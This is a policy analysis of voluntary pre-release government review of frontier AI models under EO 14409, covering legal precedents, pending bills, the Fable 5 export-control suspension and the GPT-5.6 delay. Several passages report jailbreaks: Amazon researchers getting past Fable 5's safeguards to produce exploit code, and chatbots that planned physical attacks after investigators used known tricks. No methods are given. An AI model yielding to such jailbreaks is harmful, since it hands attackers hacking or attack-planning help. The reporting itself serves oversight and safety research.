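US drug regulation moved from a timed delay to required approval after the thalidomide case. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress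 replaced the timed delay with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it could be sold.

Kelsey's refusals protected many people, but they also show that officials can get around a deadline if the rule on what counts as a complete application is loose. An official with worse motives could have used the same method to delay a good drug.

The manufacturer of thalidomide gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, and nearly 20,000 patients took it. The review covered only public sale, so it did not stop this earlier distribution. EO 14409 avoids that mistake because its 30-day period comes before the first release to outside partners.

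Today the FDA lets a company begin human trials 30 days after it applies unless the agency orders a hold, but the company can't sell the drug without approval. Review therefore gets stricter as more people are exposed to the drug. The order does the opposite, with a waiting period before the limited release and none before the public one. Copying the FDA would be difficult, though. A drug maker can test a drug against a defined disease and measure who recovers, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

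Foreign-investment review is the closest American precedent for a mostly voluntary scheme. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It has 45 days for a review and 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The total is 105 days, with a short extension in extraordinary cases. This period starts only when the committee accepts the filing, and parties that run out of time often withdraw and file again.

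Most buyers don't have to file, but many do because clearance generally protects a deal from later challenge. If a deal hasn't been cleared, the government can force a sale years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without seeking clearance and later had to sell it. EO 14409 offers developers no comparable protection. A company could give the government its full 30 days and still receive an export-control letter the day after launch. Developers would have a much better reason to take part if the government promised not to reopen the matter without new evidence.

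The investment rules also undercut De Mooy's claim about appeals, since courts can't review the president's decision to block a deal, only the process behind it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. The same right might be a realistic minimum for AI developers, since officials will often have secret evidence and little patience for a long appeal.

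### Europe and China

The European Union relies on notification for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The law imposes no waiting period before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

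Britain has no such law for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them before release by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues consider the British government's role more institutionalised than the American government's, though both arrangements are voluntary.

China's registration system is in practice an approval system. A company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, and it waits for the regulator to accept the registration before launching. Under a 2024 technical standard, models should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they ought not to answer. Chinese developers therefore know part of what their models need to do to pass, which American developers do not. But the assessment concentrates on political and social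 content, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally.

| Scheme | Waiting period | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | Up to 30 days before partner release, if the developer agrees | The order is silent too, so the developer may release |
| US encryption exports (sensitive products, private customers) | 30 days, not counting holds | The company may export |
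| US drug trials | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| US drug sales | Until approval | The drug stays off the market |
| US foreign-investment review | Usually up to 105 days | The deal may close, but the government can still undo it |
| EU general-purpose models | None | The developer may release |
| Chinese public AI services | Until registration | The service stays closed to the public |

### Bills that would make review compulsory

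Several bills in Congress would replace the voluntary arrangement with differing legal requirements. The best known is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the discussion draft, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a duty to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at deployment. The bill would not require government approval of a model. Large developers would also have to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, whose authorised budget would rise to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. In exchange, developers would get relief from state laws on model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this relief would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

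Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They introduced it on 23 July. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

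The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mainly a notification scheme. A developer could publish its safety report as late as the day it releases the model, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish by then. If it released the model under confidentiality for security reasons, as it might to trusted partners, it could postpone publication by sending the report to the Commerce Department first. Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file before they could develop or deploy a frontier model. This requirement is weaker than a safety licence because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill lists no safety grounds for rejecting it.

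The bill's main means of stopping a model is an emergency provision. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. A licensed assessor that found such a risk was imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Most releases would go ahead without delay, and the government could lawfully stop a dangerous one if somebody recognised the danger in time.

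An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Energy Department. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill's text on congress.wiki forbids deployment by a company that doesn't comply and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not necessarily require a model to do well in the tests.

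The bill closest to EO 14409 is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA a model and information about its training and safety tests before release, and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

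This is a delay with a time limit and binding conditions. It answers De Mooy's second question much better than the order does, because a developer would know the longest possible wait and what happens if it gets no response. The NSA would also gain considerable bargaining power, since a recommendation that a company can't afford to carry out would in effect be a veto.

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI also called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The outlet saw a business interest as well as a safety concern, because large companies can more easily afford review and the rules could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. That gives Congress a reason to scrutinize the details of OpenAI's plan, but it isn't evidence that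 testing would fail.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the more practical objection that the plan's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. If Congress made review compulsory tomorrow, the agency would have to improvise its tests under a deadline. This is a good argument for funding research on these methods before requiring review. It is weaker against a narrow test of hacking, where a tester can at least see whether an attack worked.

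The November elections improved the chances of a law. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory pre-release testing. She was responding to a government investigation in which four popular chatbots refused to plan physical attacks, then complied when investigators used known tricks. EO 14409's cyber benchmark would not have tested for this.

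Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse on 3 January 2027 and have to be reintroduced. Overcoming a Senate filibuster will take 60 votes, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House would have to join them. Wiblin expects an override to be very hard at the present level of concern, and suggests adding AI provisions to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway.

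## How voluntary review becomes binding: the Anthropic suspension and the GPT-5.6 delay

Until Congress passes one of these bills, a developer can lawfully refuse the review that EO 14409 offers. OpenAI still held back its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 because officials asked it to. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale. That order probably helps explain OpenAI's decision, although the evidence for a link is weaker than it first appears.

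### Why a company might agree to wait

The argument that voluntary review is binding in practice has three premises. The government has powers over a company outside the review scheme, such as export controls and federal contracts. The company would lose more if officials used those powers than if it waited for the review. And the company believes officials are more likely to use them if it refuses. If all three are true, a company that cares only about money will wait, even if it thinks the review is useless.

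The last premise concerns the difference between two probabilities. Let W be the cost of waiting and L the loss if officials use their other powers. Let p be the chance of that loss if the company refuses review, and q the chance if it cooperates. Waiting is the cheaper choice when

W < (p − q) × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs a company $100 million and a forced withdrawal costs it $2 billion. The company should then wait if refusing to do so raises the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than 5 percentage points. Officials don't have to threaten the company, as long as it has seen that they can force a withdrawal.

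But cooperation must also make officials less likely to act against the company. If they are equally likely to act whether or not it cooperates, p − q is zero and the company gains nothing by waiting.

A company may also agree to a review for reasons other than pressure. It may want people who know about secret threats to test its model, or it may fear being blamed if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital.

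### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours with the company trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government had also approved the release.

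Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials and, at their suggestion, called Treasury Secretary Bessent the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

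Tense calls followed between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. The two sides disagree about what happened. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), senior officials told Politico that they had turned to export controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts could be accurate if Amodei refused because he found the evidence weak.

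Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

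Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic could apply for licences, so the letter it received was not an outright ban on the models. But the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

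Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says he gave no basis for them, while Reuters reports that he cited a risk that military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Both outlets had seen the letter. The most likely explanation is that Lutnick named the kind of risk the law requires but didn't describe the jailbreak or explain how it created that risk.

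The decision seems to have involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

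Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little, because they could have used those models instead. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result.

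The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July. Sources give different figures mostly because they measure different periods.

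Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. It said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government. Lutnick's 26 June letter had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

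EO 14409 lets companies choose whether to give early access, but Anthropic promised it while under an export-control order. There is no published sign that a court could enforce the company's promises, but Lutnick could send another letter if he thought it had broken them.

### OpenAI's thirteen days

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

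Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Lutnick had called Altman even though OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plans. Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, which cites the same reporting.

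A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

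OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It said publicly that this kind of government process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. CAISI tested the models further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" to OpenAI, which released the models to the public on 9 July.

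A White House official denied that anyone had needed or received permission, and said that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes EO 14409, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, in which the government approved individual customers.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not describe them, so they may have been important safety improvements or minor adjustments to the launch. He also called the exchange "collaborative" and the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), but he had good reason to be polite about officials who would probably review his next model.

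| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Licence requirement under export-control law | Request |
| Officials involved | Lutnick, after calls with Bessent and Cairncross | Two White House offices, with a warning from Lutnick |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model | At first nobody outside the company | Approved partners |
| Length | 18 days of controls, 19 without public access | 13 days of limited access |
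| Known changes | A new filter, and promises of early access and joint research | "Many changes", not described |

If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the government gained 13 days. It also gained some control over who used the model and, if Altman is right, over the model or its launch. In the terms used earlier, officials obtained information, time and conditions. They may also have had something close to a temporary veto, but OpenAI didn't test this by trying to launch without their approval.

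### Export controls on a model that stays at home

Congress designed export controls mainly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States reveals controlled technology to a foreign national. But a customer of Fable 5 only exchanges prompts and answers with Anthropic's servers.

The Commerce Department had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

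The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with ordinary customer access could extract part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of the other model's answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, questions this argument. It notes that under the existing rules, giving a foreign national in the United States the executable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model an export.

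Commerce could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to build software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this is arguable. But it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were failing to block such answers, which the two sides disputed. He considers the weights a better legal fit, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights would hardly affect customers, who have no access to them, but would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who might fix a jailbreak.

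The two provisions that Lutnick cited also have problems. One concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but his letter covered every foreign national, including Canadian civilians. The other lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", but the same section of the statute describes an interagency process for identifying them. Kessler said no interagency review took place, so a court might ask how Commerce identified these models.

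Such questions are hard to get before a judge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge arbitrary agency decisions, so challengers have to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide. If courts accept that argument, Commerce can keep issuing short-lived orders of doubtful legality without a judge ruling on them.

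Anthropic had even less reason to test the law. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, so it could not realistically ignore the letter. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 18 days of negotiation. The power worked despite its weak legal basis because Anthropic would have lost customers every day it spent proving its case.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment may limit what the government can do to a company that publishes a model. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The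 panel particularly objected to the officials' broad discretion and the lack of firm deadlines and adequate court review.

This reasoning would apply well to a secret letter with no end date, but the ruling is weak precedent because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said the government may still regulate what code does if the government's interest is strong enough.

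A model's weights are a harder case than source code. People can study them and build on them, but nobody can read billions of numbers like a program. The argument is strongest if officials forbid a developer to publish an open-weight model, because the government would be preventing publication.

Anthropic never tried to publish Fable 5's weights, so a free-speech challenge to the June order would have to rely on the model's answers and on users' right to receive them. That argument could be reasonable for someone who uses the model to study history. It is much less persuasive for someone who asks it to write a working attack on a bank, because the government could say it is regulating a tool.

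The export rules exempt published software, so they may be easier to apply to a company that keeps its weights secret than to one that publishes them. Switching to sanctions law might not avoid the speech problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, forbids controls on "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Fable and its answers might qualify.

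### Government contracts and the Pentagon dispute

Federal agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers and can usually cancel a contract when it no longer suits them. They can make review a condition of buying from a developer. If the developer declines, the worst they can do through procurement alone is to stop buying.

This was not enough to change Anthropic's position in February. The Pentagon contract at risk was worth up to $200 million, while investors valued the company at more than $900 billion by June. In the inequality above, L was small compared with what Anthropic thought it would lose by dropping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

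The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was a heavier penalty, because it could also discourage defence contractors from using the company's models. The label is also easier to challenge in court. The main defence statute on supply-chain risk defines it as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and a supplier that openly refuses a contract term doesn't obviously fit that description. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it when he wrote in June.

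The company could also argue that the government was punishing it for its views. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not threaten regulatory action to make others suppress speech the officials dislike. But a company has to show that its speech was the reason for the government's action, which is easier when a cabinet secretary has publicly attacked it than when an agency picks a different bidder.

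The dispute made people suspicious of the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, while Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later, before its launch, is some evidence that officials were worried about the technology and not only about Anthropic. However, Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, and it came after launch.

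### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. The Act's best-known provision lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before other customers'. The Act also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and demand information about an industry, as Biden's 2023 order did.

The priority power fits a request for computing time much better than a request for a different model. Under Commerce's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could say that it has never sold a version of Claude without its limits on surveillance and weapons. The government would answer that it was ordering the same product with different settings. Courts have little precedent on whether retraining a model makes it a new product.

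Using the act to delay a public release would be harder still. An allocation order can require a company to stop certain activities. But before using one to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A hosted model isn't scarce in the way steel is, although the chips that run it may be.

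Unlike Truman in the steel case, a president who used the Defense Production Act against an AI developer could rely on a statute, so the dispute would be over how much the statute allows. Settling it would probably take months, and the developer would again have to decide whether it could wait that long.

### Emergency power or open-ended discretion

Officials had some good reasons to act quickly on 12 June. A company with deep knowledge of Anthropic's technology had told them that the safeguards on a powerful hacking model had failed, and anyone could sign up to use that model. Officials couldn't determine within a day how serious the jailbreak was. The order was also reversible, and Lutnick lifted it once Anthropic had a fix. OpenAI's limited release was less restrictive, since chosen partners could use the models throughout and everyone else waited less than two weeks.

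These reasons justify the first weekend of the suspension better than the two weeks that followed. By Monday, technical staff from both sides were in the same building. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Officials may have worried about foreign staff at those partners, but they never said so publicly. Meanwhile, defenders lost access to the version of the model built for them.

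Businesses that had put Fable 5 into their own products had no notice and nobody to appeal to. If they had regained access but the licence requirement had remained, they might still have had to keep foreign employees away from any internal tool or automated agent that passed requests to the model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

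The Commerce Department could have acted on Friday and still published its reasons a week later, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. Just Security proposes public guidance on the threat, what a company must do to resolve it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical criteria for the models it wants to control. Either would let developers anticipate restrictions. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets up a transparent process for it.

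The two cases strongly support the first premise of the argument for why companies comply. The government has other powers, and it could take a model away from the public within hours. The cases also support the second premise, since 19 days without Fable 5 were plainly worse for Anthropic than 13 days of limited release were for OpenAI, especially because Anthropic had just filed to go public.

The evidence for the third premise is weaker. A former Trump administration official told Fox Business that the president will force changes on a company that is slow to address problems (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). OpenAI's executives told reporters that the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concluded that cooperation "doesn't seem all that voluntary". But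 a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so OpenAI might have accepted a limited launch even without Lutnick's letter.

Anthropic had taken part in a pre-release review, so Commerce did not punish it for refusing one. The government says Anthropic refused a demand to fix or withdraw a model already on the market. The review did not protect Anthropic from an order three days after launch, which makes cooperation look less valuable to the next developer. Neither company launched on schedule after declining a review, so it is unclear what officials would do to one that did.

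## Trusted partner lists: who gets a model first

When Lutnick began to relax the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, he named the organisations that could regain access to the model, and everyone else still needed an export licence.

Trusted partners are early users that the government chose or helped choose. Trusted partner lists are easy to confuse with other limits on access. In a customer identity check, a developer confirms that applicants are who they claim to be and admits everyone who passes, whereas a partner list can leave out an honest and well-run hospital. An export licence concerns foreign recipients, and exporting without one can be a crime. In a company's own early-access programme, the developer picks the partners and needn't consult officials.

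Real schemes mix these features. Lutnick's list was legally a set of exemptions from a licence requirement. Anthropic started Project Glasswing as its own programme, and officials later took an interest in who belonged to it.

A trusted partner list is meant to give defenders a head start. A software company that gets the model some weeks before criminals do can use it to find the worst flaws in its own software, fix them and send the fixes to its users. This works only if the fixes arrive before the wider release and nobody leaks the model in the meantime.

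### Section 3(b)(iii) and the list of about 100

EO 14409 covers the choice of partners in one clause, section 3(b)(iii), which lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to covered frontier models. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The word "collaborate" leaves unclear who has the final say. It could mean that a developer proposes names for officials to comment on, or that officials can veto any name. The clause sets no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for removing one. "Secure innovation" is also broad enough to cover a software company that protects only its own products.

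Section 2(c)(iii) directs CISA to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so CISA could comply without putting any rural hospitals on a partner list.

The best-documented list is the annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that it covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, while *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported more than 100 companies and institutions. According to GovCon Wire, the Commerce Department did not disclose the number of members or the criteria for including them. Anthropic described the members only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

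The letter, which Axios saw, also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. That removed one of the worst side effects of the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex had legal effect for only four days, until he lifted the controls, but De Mooy still counted about 100 organisations with access in August.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had in the partner list for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). In a memo to staff, Altman described customer-by-customer approval.

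In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had gone further and was now dictating who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the story). One source said the White House would make these decisions through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

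Some outlets treated the claim as settled. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI "now require government approval", but relied on CNBC's unnamed sources. Section 2(d) of the order calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate scans and patches, and gives it no role in choosing partners. If the sources are right, officials have given the clearinghouse a power that the order doesn't mention.

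Companies wanted to join even though applicants did not know how the programme worked. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

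Mozilla's result is the clearest success because the company both found and fixed the flaws. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total.

Anthropic published more about the open-source projects it scanned itself. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75, or 14%.

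The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated a lower rate of about 6%, from 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Its count probably includes less serious flaws, which would explain the difference.

Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise, since maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But it also described a shortage of people to do the work. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

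In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about the missing details is partly fair. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal practice and protects users, but publishing the share of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed would help attackers very little.

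Business customers made more repairs in less time with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Using it in Anthropic's security product, they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to fix. Still, the comparison suggests that early access helps most when partners can make the repairs themselves, because those that only find flaws in other people's software add to a queue of repairs that is already too long.

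The organisations that joined Glasswing in June are based in more than 15 countries and include some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but no government office could vet that many individually.

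### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak works more like an identity check with several levels. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, including writing attacks to test a system.

The tiers differ greatly in what a user can do. On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% under Blue. OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors how they use the models and requires them to make legal promises about that use. From September it also required individual members to log in with hardware security keys.

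OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger repair figures than Anthropic does. Between March and June, OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks counted more than 500,000. These figures aren't comparable with Glasswing's, because a finding can be minor and the tool reached far more codebases than a short partner list would.

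Another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, addresses the shortage of people by having security researchers check reports and proposed patches before passing them to open-source maintainers. The first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of finished patches.

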